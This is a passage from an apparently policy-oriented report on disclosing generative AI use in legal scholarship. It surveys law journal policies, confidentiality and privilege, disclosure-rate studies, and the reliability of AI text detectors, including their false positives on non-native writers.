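| Took the central argument, in 300 words | Disclose | No notice | Disclose |
| Had it draft 6,000 of 10,000 words | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |

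A student who finds the questions too abstract can ask whether they would thank a person for the same help. Law articles often begin with a footnote thanking colleagues and research assistants. Few authors would thank a friend for fixing commas, but most would thank one who suggested the argument.

The test's main weakness is that authors apply it to themselves, and they may prefer to answer no. Stanford Law Review has the same problem because it asks authors to use their best judgment. Its *Article Submissions* reduces the problem by having every author fill in a disclosure form, whether or not they used AI. An author who wants to hide AI use then has to make a false statement, which is harder to explain later than silence.

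### What law journals require

Several leading American law reviews adopted or changed their AI rules in 2026, so their practice is still unsettled. NYU Law Review (2026) says in its August policy that it cannot anticipate every change AI will bring.

Some journals have no materiality threshold. Penn Law Review requires authors to disclose any use of AI in preparing a submission, starting with its Volume 175. SMU Law Review has a similar rule for submissions received after April 2026. Under these rules, authors don't have to decide what is material, but editors receive disclosures about spelling that are of little use to them. Virginia Law Review asks only about "substantive" use, which leaves more to the author's judgment.

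Other journals restrict the use of AI itself. The Georgetown Law Journal requires authors to promise that generative AI did not help write their text, including the footnotes. The Australian Journal of Asian Law's *Declaration Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* bars work produced by generative AI. The journal, based at Melbourne Law School, allows AI proofreading, but authors must acknowledge it in a footnote at the start of the article. This is stricter than the two-question test and may burden authors whose first language isn't English the most.

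The Australian form could also confuse an honest author. One item is a confirmation that the author used no generative AI in producing the article, and a later, separate item covers AI proofreading. Many grammar tools now run on generative AI, so an author who used one may not know how to answer the first item.

Indian policies vary too. NLU Delhi's *AI Policy* (2025) covers all submissions to the university's law journals, from articles to book reviews, and also applies to peer reviewers and editors. It defines an AI tool as software that can produce, analyse or transform text, images or data, which is broad enough to include a translation app. NLU Delhi says the policy follows guidelines from India's University Grants Commission. The *Policy on Generative AI* of a non-law journal at Christ University is narrower. Authors must declare generative AI, but they don't have to disclose AI help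 with language and grammar. The policy strongly discourages using generative AI for the literature review, methodology or results.

Ethics bodies can spread such rules across many journals. The student-run National Law School of India Review, for example, based its ethics statement on guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals internationally. CLEA's guidelines could spread similarly if journals refer to them in their own policies.

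#### Where and when to disclose

Where the disclosure statement appears determines who reads it. Virginia and Stanford collect disclosures on a form, which helps their editors but doesn't by itself inform readers. Christ University's journal puts the declaration after the conflict-of-interest statement. The Australian footnote is the hardest to miss. If disclosure is meant to let readers judge AI's influence, the published article needs at least a short version of the statement.

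Journals also have to choose when to ask about AI use. Stanford asks at submission, so its editors can decide which parts to check before they accept an article. But authors who fear rejection have a reason not to disclose. California Law Review's *AI Author Policy* (2026) has authors sign an agreement on AI use and disclosure after the journal accepts their work. Authors have less to lose by disclosing at that stage, but the editors have already chosen the article. A journal could ask at submission and share the answers with the staff who check citations, but not with those who choose the articles.

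California allows other law journals to reuse the wording of its agreement, so journals that adapt CLEA's guidelines could build on it. For its own text, CLEA could reasonably combine a threshold like Stanford's with a published footnote. It could also adopt the accuracy rules in SCRIPTed's *AI Policy*, which requires authors to verify every citation independently. Under that policy, an invented reference can lead to rejection or an investigation even if the author disclosed using AI.

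### Why an AI tool cannot be an author

The journals at Edinburgh and Christ University and the Statelessness and Citizenship Review all refuse to list an AI tool as an author. Kant's reason was that nobody can hold the tool responsible for the work.

Journals expect authors to answer questions about their sources, correct mistakes after publication and accept the consequences of misconduct. A chatbot can generate a reply to an editor's question, but it won't lose a job or reputation if the reply is false. It also can't sign a publishing agreement. Its developer could sign one, but can't sensibly vouch for an article it has never seen.

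One objection to this reasoning is that journals sometimes publish articles by scholars who have died, and nobody can hold them responsible either. Usually a co-author or editor vouches for the text instead. If one answerable living person is enough, a student could name a chatbot as second author and accept all the responsibility. Kant's reason clearly shows that an AI tool can't be an article's only author, but it is a weaker argument against listing one as a co-author. The best reply is that readers take a second name to mean that two people are responsible for the work, and in this case only one would be.

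Responsibility is also different from credit. A supervisor who vouches for a dissertation does not become its author. If a chatbot supplied an article's argument and only the student is named as author, readers will know whom to blame for mistakes, but they will give the student too much credit. A ban on AI authorship therefore makes disclosure more important, because readers can learn what the tool contributed only from the disclosure statement.

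Kant's argument would still apply to a model that wrote better articles than any professor, unless someone found a way to hold the model accountable.

### Confidential material

The unpublished manuscripts, research data and client information that Kant warned about need a separate rule, because a disclosure statement informs only the article's readers. The clients, interviewees and manuscript authors at risk may never see it.

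Pasting a document into an online chatbot sends the text to the provider's computers. Depending on the contract and the user's settings, the provider may store the text, let its staff review it, or use it to train later models. The provider may keep a copy even after the user deletes the conversation. Universities can often negotiate stricter terms than those of a free account. Researchers can avoid the transfer by running a model on their own computer, although models that fit on a laptop are usually less capable.

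#### Consent and privacy

Permission must come from the person whose interests are at stake. Authors can upload their own drafts, but they need every co-author's agreement to upload a co-written one. Peer reviewers have no right to share another person's unpublished ideas. Christ University's *Policy on Generative AI* lets reviewers and editors use AI only for administrative and language-related tasks, and requires them to maintain confidentiality even then.

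An interviewee who agrees to be recorded and quoted has not necessarily agreed to let an AI company store the recording. A student who plans to transcribe interviews with AI should ask for that permission on the consent form before the first interview, because asking afterwards is awkward and some interviewees may be impossible to reach.

Removing names does not always make people anonymous. Mishra and colleagues warn that technical research has shown how people can be identified from anonymised data. The risk is especially high in legal research because court cases are often public. Describing an interviewee as "a woman judge who heard the dam dispute" may identify her as clearly as her name would.

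#### Privilege

Client information raises a further problem because it may be covered by legal privilege, which allows a client to keep certain communications with a lawyer from being used as evidence. Unlike the duty of confidentiality, which the lawyer owes to the client, privilege also protects the client against the opposing party and the court. It generally depends on the communication remaining confidential.

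If a student in a law school's legal aid clinic pastes a client's account of events into a public chatbot, the opposing party could argue that the clinic lost privilege by sharing the account with an outsider. The clinic could reply that the provider only processed the text on the lawyer's behalf, as an outside translator might. That reply would be stronger if the contract stops the provider from reading or reusing the text. A client who asks a chatbot for legal advice without involving a lawyer has a weaker claim to privilege, because a chatbot is not a lawyer.

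India's existing bar rules don't address how AI processing affects privilege, the law student Manoj Rahul points out in Bar and Bench's *What the India AI Impact Summit means for Indian legal practice* (2026). He adds that AI tools often store data on servers outside India, so lawyers who send them privileged material can't be sure they have met their duty of confidentiality. The American Bar Association, by contrast, said in a July 2024 opinion that lawyers owe their full duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision whichever AI tool they use.

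The gap would affect many more students if Indian law schools adopted Kant's proposal for compulsory legal aid work, because every student might then handle client files. Schools should settle their rules on AI before that happens.

#### A workable rule

Law schools could adapt regulation 48 of the draft Regulations, a rule for courts. It says that nobody may transfer sensitive judicial data, which includes information that identifies parties, witnesses or their lawyers, to an external system without written authorisation. An external system is any that the court does not own, manage or directly control, which would include almost every commercial chatbot.

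National Law University, Jodhpur supports protecting this data but considers the definition too wide, since it could cover the National Informatics Centre, the government body that runs much of the courts' technology. The university also calls separate written permission for each transfer unworkable. A law clinic would face the same problem if a supervisor had to approve each document. It would be more practical for the school to approve one or two tools after reading their terms on training, storage and deletion, and to forbid entering client information into any others.

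Even with an approved tool, students should enter only the information the task requires. Regulation 48 also applies this principle to courts. For example, a student looking for cases on eviction notice periods does not need to enter the tenant's name.

Besides the limits that confidentiality places on what authors may upload, SCRIPTed also rules out uses that breach copyright or a contract. Judgments are public documents, but a subscription database's terms may forbid users from copying its editors' summaries into a chatbot.

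### A poor statement and a good one

In an invented example, a student submits an article on whether employers are liable when overwork causes psychiatric injury. The article compares India, Kenya and Singapore and cites 25 authorities. The student used ChatGPT to search for judgments, summarise two long ones and edit the English.

A poor disclosure statement might read:

> The author used AI tools responsibly to support research and improve language, and has reviewed all content for accuracy.

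This may be true, but it doesn't help an editor much. A student who had taken the thesis from a chatbot and let it rewrite every paragraph could sign the same sentence. The sentence doesn't name the tool or indicate which parts to check more closely, and "reviewed" could mean anything from reading 25 judgments to rereading the article once.

A good statement would be more specific:

> I used ChatGPT, with web search on, between 3 and 20 August 2026. I asked it for judgments from India, Kenya and Singapore on employers' liability for psychiatric injury, and it suggested 14. I found 11 of them on court websites or recognised databases and cite six. I could not find the other three and did not use them. I found my remaining 19 authorities without AI. In Part III, I say that I found no Kenyan appeal judgment on the point. I relied for this on the AI search and my own search of one free database,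 so I may have missed some. ChatGPT also summarised the judgments cited in notes 12 and 31, which I then read in full. The second summary had left out a limit on the employer's duty, which I explain in Part II. ChatGPT suggested changes to grammar and phrasing throughout, and I accepted or rejected each one. It did not suggest the argument or draft any paragraph. I checked all 25 authorities against the published judgments and kept a record. I entered no confidential material into ChatGPT.

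The good statement covers the three things a court could ask about under regulation 43(4): which tool the author used, how much it helped, and how the author verified the output. It helps the editor decide to check notes 12 and 31 and the claim about Kenya first, because an AI error would most likely have survived there. It also commits the student to facts an editor can test, so the student can't claim the statement was just vague if the record shows no check of note 12 or a draft turns up with whole paragraphs from ChatGPT.

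The dates matter because providers change their models often. National Law University, Jodhpur describes cloud-hosted models as "updated weekly", so the name ChatGPT alone doesn't identify the software the student used. The student should also include the model's name if the tool displays it.

The student's disclosure of the three missing judgments and the faulty summary is good evidence that the student checked the output, so editors would be mistaken to penalise it. Those who do will receive vaguer statements in future.

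The student would have to adapt the statement to each journal. Penn Law Review would want all of it. Stanford Law Review exempts minor copy editing, so the language paragraph might be unnecessary there if the edits were light. The Australian Journal of Asian Law would want the proofreading acknowledged in the opening footnote, and the student would need to ask whether its editors accept AI summaries at all. Before signing the promise that The Georgetown Law Journal requires, the student should ask whether accepting a chatbot's phrasing counts as help with writing. For a journal with little space, the published footnote could be much shorter, with the full statement kept by the editors:

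> I used ChatGPT in August 2026 to search for judgments, summarise two (notes 12 and 31) and edit my English. I read both judgments in full, checked all authorities against the published text and developed the argument myself.

Writing the statement can also reveal a gap in the research. If the student had relied on the second summary without opening the judgment, they would have to admit in an honest statement that they had not read the case in note 31. No journal should accept that, but a student who notices the gap before submitting still has time to read the case.

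## Whether people disclose when a rule tells them to

A detailed disclosure like the good one above is useful only if authors are willing to write one. Most studies so far have found that few authors disclose AI use, even to journals that require it.

### Journals and conferences

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and almost all of these policies required disclosure. A search of 75,172 papers published since 2023 found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about one in 1,000. The disclosure rate was rising, but by the study's estimate, about 40 papers still used AI in early 2025 for every one that disclosed it.

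That ratio probably overstates how many authors broke a rule. The search covered methods and acknowledgements sections, but a few journals collect disclosures on a form or in a cover letter that readers never see. Many journals also exempt grammar correction, which the estimate can't separate from drafting.

Researchers seem more likely to disclose AI use when the statement has a prominent place in the paper. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) examined a sample of engineering articles that included subscription journals. Of the articles published in 2025, 3.7% disclosed AI help with writing, and four in five of those disclosures were in Elsevier journals. Elsevier, which asks authors to put a separate declaration in the manuscript, had a disclosure rate of 7.0%, compared with 1.4% at Wiley, another large publisher. But even 7.0% is low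 compared with the AI use reported in an August 2025 Wiley survey, cited by Cokyasar, in which 84% of researchers said they used AI tools in their work.

Since 2023, the JAMA Network's medical journals have required every author to answer a question about AI use, which is harder to overlook than a line in the instructions. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, although the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. The BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of manuscripts over the following months. In recent surveys, 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. Those surveys asked about research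 in general, so someone who often uses AI could still honestly answer no for a particular paper, but that probably doesn't explain all of the roughly tenfold gap.

The American Association for Cancer Research compared disclosures with the manuscripts submitted to its journals. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on the submissions and found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts from 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, though they were required to, according to Price (2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*). That figure presumably covers only authors whose text the detector had flagged.

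Computer scientists disclose far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and EMNLP, a language technology conference.

| Where | What authors had to do | Papers with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Many fields, since 2023 (He and Bu) | Varied by journal | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network, 2023–2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Answer a question at submission | 2.7% |
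| Engineering, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Varied by publisher | 3.7% |
| BMJ Group, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Disclose at submission | 5.7% |
| EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Disclose in the paper or a checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Encouraged to add a separate section | 64% |

The two conferences' disclosure rates are too high to be due to their forms alone. Computer scientists may use AI more than doctors do, and they probably have less reason to be embarrassed about it.

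A high disclosure rate doesn't guarantee informative statements. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. Justice Prathiba Singh predicted this for Indian courts when she said declarations would become templates. The 95 copies were less than 1% of the ICLR disclosures, but the rest often contained little information too, and more than three-quarters did not accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend a standard template with blanks for the tasks and the checks. This would make statements more complete, but authors could copy each other's answers just as easily.

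### Declarations at Canada's Federal Court

Canada's Federal Court has required parties to declare AI-generated content since December 2023, but it received few declarations in 2024, even though lawyers' duties to the court might make them more forthcoming than scientists. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that the court had received two declarations almost a year after the rule began. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, put the total for 2024 at "three or four" in almost 28,000 filings. If people had used generative AI in 1% of those filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

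At a meeting with the Canadian Bar Association (CBA) in May 2025, the count of declarations was still only four or five. The CBA's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) also record that over half of those at a recent immigration law meeting said they used AI. They may have meant using it for emails or internal notes, which they don't have to declare, but it is hard to believe that almost none of them used it for a court document.

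Crampton offered three explanations: people weren't using AI to draft submissions, didn't know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. The court had already promised in May 2024 not to think less of a filing because of a declaration, and in November it posted videos explaining the rule, but declarations remained rare. In a later decision, the Federal Court described a litigant who knew about the rule and admitted using AI but still hadn't filed a declaration.

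Some lawyers may also have misunderstood how much the rule covers. In his video, Justice Alan Diner said that a lawyer who asks AI for the leading cases must declare that use, even after verifying every case. Many careful lawyers would probably regard asking for those cases as ordinary research.

In June 2025, Canada's Federal Court ordered a lawyer to pay C$100 for not disclosing AI use, its first such order. The court found out only because the lawyer had cited two fake cases, Schmitz (2025) reports in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. Chief Justice Crampton warned that later penalties could be higher. In March 2026, the court ordered an organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, a heavier award, over AI-invented cases, according to Singh (2026) in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case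 law filing*.

Other Canadian courts and tribunals also discover AI use through fake citations. Western Standard's *Tax Court judge slams AI-generated fake case law in CRA dispute* reports that researchers found 132 decisions over two years in which one of them had noticed an invented authority. This kind of enforcement catches people who failed to check their citations, but it will probably never catch a lawyer who checks every citation and doesn't declare the AI use.

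### Estimating use that nobody declares

Researchers who estimate undeclared AI use usually start with words that language models overuse, such as "underscore", "intricate" and "pivotal". Cokyasar counted how often 31 such words appeared in engineering abstracts, fitted a trend to the years before ChatGPT, and extended it to 2025. The trend predicted 27.0 of these words per 10,000, but there were 55.4. Four other formal words, such as "moreover", were less common than their own trend predicted, so academic writing had not simply become more formal.

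To estimate how much writing involves AI, He and Bu treated the published abstracts as a mixture of human and AI writing and calculated which mixture best fitted the adjectives in them. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones, and researchers find it in 3% of a new batch. If the AI share is *s*, then:

1% × (1 − *s*) + 11% × *s* = 3%

This gives *s* = 20%. Real studies combine many words, because any one of them might become fashionable for other reasons.

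The same example shows why the method can't identify which abstracts AI wrote. Of 1,000 abstracts, AI wrote 200. The word appears in 22 of those and in 8 of the 800 written by humans. An editor who took the word as proof of AI use would accuse 8 innocent authors and miss 178 of the 200 AI-written abstracts. The estimate of 20% is still right, because it depends only on the totals.

Real abstracts overlap in the same way. In Cokyasar's study, a third of the abstracts from before ChatGPT contained at least one of the 31 words, and 46% of the later ones contained none. The average abstract has about 189 words, so using "crucial" once gives it a rate of 53 per 10,000 words, almost exactly the 2025 average. Law schools can use such estimates to see whether AI use is growing across a whole year's dissertations, but the estimates don't justify questioning an individual student.

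### What disclosure does to trust

Some evidence supports authors who worry that disclosure will count against them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested how people judge someone who admits using AI, in tasks ranging from communication to art. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently tended to trust the person less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The effect was weaker among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann also found that it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so authors can't count on readers to forgive a disclosure because a rule required it.

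People lost even more trust in someone when a third party exposed their AI use. Authors who expect to be found out are therefore better off disclosing it themselves.

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, describes an earlier experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 Americans about researchers who delegated part of a project to a language model or to a PhD student. Participants had less trust in the researchers who used the model and expected their results to be less accurate. They had no information about how anyone had checked the output, so they may have assumed the worst. They were also members of the public, and an examiner or editor might react differently.

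In a newer experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026), whose results Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise, labels describing how much AI had contributed to research abstracts increased readers' trust. Readers speculated about whether AI was involved when there was no label, and adding one ended the speculation. They gave the highest clarity ratings to abstracts labelled as written by a person and edited by AI, and the lowest quality and trust ratings to those labelled as entirely AI-written.

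The results may differ because readers assume different things when there is no disclosure. Readers who assume a person did all the work would think less of a writer who admits AI help, while those who already suspect AI would be reassured to learn that it only edited the text. If so, the penalty for disclosing light use should shrink as AI becomes ordinary, while the penalty for having AI write the whole text could remain. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* reports that Schilke and Reimann consider it unclear whether the penalty will fade.

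### When silence pays

A disclosure rule can penalise honesty if readers mark down authors who disclose and nobody catches those who don't. Suppose an examiner, perhaps without realising it, takes 3 marks off a dissertation because the student disclosed using AI, while a student caught hiding it loses 30. A student who cares only about marks will then stay silent if the chance of being caught is below 10%. If the chance is 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 300 marks to make disclosure the better choice. Removing the 3-mark deduction would make disclosure the better choice however small the chance of being caught.

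Most students don't calculate like this, and many would disclose out of principle. But uncertainty can also discourage disclosure. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that journals don't clearly explain how they evaluate disclosures, so authors may fear a lower score for admitting that AI polished their English. He and Bu also suggest that some authors stay silent to protect their reputation, while others don't know the policy or can't tell which uses it covers.

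The uses of AI that authors disclose are consistent with this fear. In the BMJ study, 87% of those who disclosed AI use said they had used it to improve their writing, and only about 6% mentioned using it to generate data or output. Editing is the safest use to admit, since over 90% of academics in a *Nature* survey cited by Mirończuk accepted it under at least some conditions. However, authors may mostly disclose editing because they use AI for it more than for anything else.

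#### Ways to make honesty cheaper

One remedy is to require every author to include a statement about AI use, even if it only says "none used". Authors could no longer avoid the subject by saying nothing, and readers would get used to seeing statements. But the JAMA Network already asks every author, and its low disclosure rate suggests that some answer no when they should answer yes.

A law school or journal can also promise not to penalise permitted uses. The Federal Court's experience shows that a promise may not be enough, perhaps because lawyers doubted that judges could ignore what they had read. Journals can make the promise more credible by withholding the disclosure statement from reviewers until they have judged the article. Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend this for language help in particular, because disclosing it can reveal that the author isn't a native English speaker.

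Examiners can't always do the same, since they need to know whether the reasoning is the student's own. If a chatbot suggested the central argument, it is fair to give the student less credit for it, but the student will still see that being honest lowered their mark. Teachers can avoid most of this conflict by deciding in advance which skill they are assessing and permitting only AI uses that leave that skill to the student. Examiners then have no reason to deduct marks when a student discloses a permitted use.

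The consequences of not disclosing should also depend on what the author hid. A student who forgot to mention a grammar tool could correct the statement. One who signed "none used" after a chatbot drafted a chapter has made a false statement, and the law school could treat it as misconduct. Letting authors correct a statement without penalty before anyone questions it would help, because an author who regrets staying silent has little reason to admit it if doing so brings the full punishment.

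### From science to law

Scientific papers often have many authors, and the person filling in the disclosure form may not know how the others used AI. The BMJ manuscripts averaged more than eight authors. Disclosure might be more complete in law, at least where authors work without research assistants, because a student writing a dissertation alone knows how they used AI.

Admitting AI help may, however, hurt a legal scholar more than a scientist. A biologist whose prose came from a chatbot can still point to the experiment. In a law article, the written argument is most of the contribution, so readers may react more strongly to learning that AI drafted it. The Canadian court figures also give little reason to expect lawyers to disclose more readily than scientists, although a lawyer might worry about harming a client's case, a concern academic authors don't have.

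Estimates of AI use don't transfer directly to legal research either. He and Bu found that AI use grew less in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. Words such as "furthermore" and "consequently" were also common in legal writing long before ChatGPT, so researchers would need a separate baseline from older law articles.

### Choosing who must make a statement

Requiring a statement only from authors who used AI creates the least paperwork, but it has the weakest record of getting people to disclose. In Cokyasar's sample, only 1.3% of engineering articles outside Elsevier disclosed AI help in 2025, and the Federal Court received almost no declarations. A missing statement is also impossible to interpret, because the author may have used no AI, considered the use too minor, missed the rule or decided to hide it.

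Requiring a statement from every author removes some of that ambiguity, since no one can later claim to have missed the question, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes authors much more honest.

Asking authors about AI use only when something looks wrong spares most of them from disclosing it, so disclosure reduces trust in only a few. Singapore's courts do this, and the Federal Court of Australia has a practice note under which it can direct parties to disclose AI use. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that a New York court committee preferred to rely on the lawyer's signature to certify that a filing contains nothing fictitious. Both approaches suit courts, which can punish a false answer, but they suit scholarship less well because readers would learn nothing about AI's role in an article that raised no suspicion.

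For dissertations and journal articles, CLEA could reasonably recommend that everyone include a short statement on AI use, and that examiners and editors have the right to ask for the author's records. The main reason is that readers would no longer have to guess whether a missing statement means no AI was used. There is less evidence that more people would tell the truth. The comparisons between journals can't prove that they would, because the journals' authors differ in how much they use AI as well as in the forms they fill in.

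A law school could test whether a mandatory form affects disclosure by randomly assigning half of its dissertation students to complete one and asking the other half for a statement only if they used AI. If both groups are large, their actual AI use should be similar, so a clear difference in the share disclosing it would show the effect of the form. The school could then survey students anonymously after the marks are final to estimate how many in each group had used AI without disclosing it.

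## Judging student work without relying on AI detectors

When an examiner suspects that a student used AI without disclosing it, the law school needs a way to check. Kant warned against treating an AI detector's result as proof, but he relied on a 2023 study, and detectors have changed a lot since then.

### The study Kant cited

Kant's figures match those in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The Stanford team collected 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14. People wrote all the TOEFL essays by 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

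In March 2023, the team ran the essays through seven detectors: Originality.AI, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words in a text. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because the model generates likely words. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so their essays can have low perplexity too.

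The team tested this explanation by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. When it made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, their false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%, so an honest student could have avoided suspicion by using AI. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose from 5% to 57%.

The study was a small pilot, and its two groups differed in more than language because the TOEFL writers took a different test from the American children and answered different questions. Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model that was already old in 2023. The study did not test Turnitin, the detector in the best-known Indian dispute over AI use by a law student.

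### How detectors perform now

The best commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes on unedited human writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays. The essays from before ChatGPT were almost certainly human, so any flagged were false positives. GPTZero, at its strictest setting, wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the pre-ChatGPT applicants, and its rival Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no higher rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

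This is better evidence for a law school than the 2023 study because the essays came from adults applying for a real degree. The low false-positive rates count only essays that the detectors labelled as AI-written. Both products also label essays "mixed" if they judge them to be partly human, and counting those as AI produced many more false positives.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that 99 established authors wrote before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4%, mostly fiction. These authors don't represent students writing in a third language well, but the result shows that false positives are no longer common in every product.

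Researchers and companies have also retested the original TOEFL essays. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran them through Plagramme, a commercial detector, which flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores barely correlated with how predictable the words were, so perplexity doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The same researchers found no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech.

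GPTZero reports that the November 2026 version of its detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, and Pangram reports the same for its own detector. Both companies sell their detectors and could have adjusted them to get these essays right, because the essays have been public since 2023. Even without such adjustments, a detector that wrongly flags about 3% of similar essays could flag none in a sample of 91.

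| Human writing | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays (Liang and colleagues) | Average of seven, 2023 | 61% |
| Same essays (Al Ali and colleagues) | Plagramme | 23% |
| Same essays (GPTZero) | GPTZero 5.0, company's own test | 0% |
| Applications from before ChatGPT (Isley and colleagues) | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| Same applications (Isley and colleagues) | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
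| Established authors (Epoch AI) | Originality.ai | 4% |

These results weaken Kant's example. A law school using a leading commercial detector in 2026 should not expect it to flag three in five honest essays by non-native speakers.

Results still depend heavily on which detector is used. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT, and found false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on 41,743 American school essays. Most were more likely to flag students still learning English, though the size of the bias varied widely. A teacher who uses the first free detector that comes up in a search may get a result no better than those from 2023.

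According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Schools should therefore not run short exam answers through a detector.

#### Edited and disguised text

Detectors are much less useful when a student writes an essay and then has AI edit it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested this with 642 published abstracts. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Google's Gemini reworked the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

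The instructions to Gemini called for better prose and at least some changes, which goes beyond correcting grammar. But a student polishing an essay in a second language might ask for something similar. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) describes a similar result by Wang and colleagues, in which a detector classified almost all of a set of human-written letters as human, but flagged 75% to 85% of them after ChatGPT had polished them.

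Two students who made the same permitted use of AI could get very different detector scores because they used different chatbots. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero gave an average AI probability of 56% to abstracts improved with Gemini and 20% to those improved with ChatGPT.

Students who want to hide AI use can run the text through a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to get past detectors. Karr and colleagues found that detectors flagged fewer than 4% of the AI-written or AI-edited abstracts after this rewriting. Students can also ask a model to copy an author's style. When Epoch AI tested this by giving models samples of an author's work, the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of the resulting passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

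If a school permits language editing with disclosure, its detector could flag students who followed the rule and miss those who deliberately evaded it. This is now a stronger argument against relying on detectors than the one Kant used. Better accuracy on untouched human writing wouldn't solve the problem, because detectors don't measure whether the ideas in an essay are the student's own.

### What a flag means for a disciplinary panel

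A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest essays it flags. A disciplinary panel needs to know the share of flagged essays that are honest, which also depends on how many students used AI.

Take 200 essays, 40 of them machine-written, and a detector that catches 80% of those. It correctly flags 32 essays and misses 8. The other 160 are honest, and the number it wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate:

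| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | Machine-written essays flagged | Share of flagged essays that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 32 | 5% |
| 10% | 16 | 32 | 33% |
| 61% | 97.6 | 32 | 75% |

If a panel punished everyone the detector flagged, it would be wrong three times out of four at the 2023 average false-positive rate for TOEFL essays, and about once in 20 at a rate of 1%. The lower error rate is much better, but it is still high for a finding that could affect a law graduate's career.

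The 5% figure also holds only if a fifth of the essays are machine-written. If just 4 of the 200 were, the same detector would correctly flag about 3 essays and wrongly flag about 2, so 38% of the flagged essays would be the students' own work. A panel therefore can't tell from the detector's advertised accuracy alone how likely a student is to be guilty.

Humanizers make a flag even less informative. If all 40 students with machine-written essays used one and the detector caught only 4% of them, it would flag about 1.6 of their essays. With a 1% false positive rate, it would flag just as many honest essays, so half of the flagged students would be innocent.

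Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits 30 honest essays has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. A few students might therefore face repeated accusations while most never see a false flag. A panel should be cautious about treating a second flag as confirmation of the first.

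Agreement between detectors is weak confirmation that a student used AI. In the 2023 study, all seven detectors gave the same wrong answer on 18 essays.

### The Jindal case

An Indian court had a chance to consider such evidence in 2024 but did not rule on it. Kaustubh Shakkarwar, a lawyer and master's student at O.P. Jindal Global University, failed a subject after the university concluded that he had used AI in an online examination. Parthiban (2024), in *OP Jindal Global University rubbishes LLM student's allegations on AI use*, reports that the university ran his submission through Turnitin, which classified 88% of it as AI-generated.

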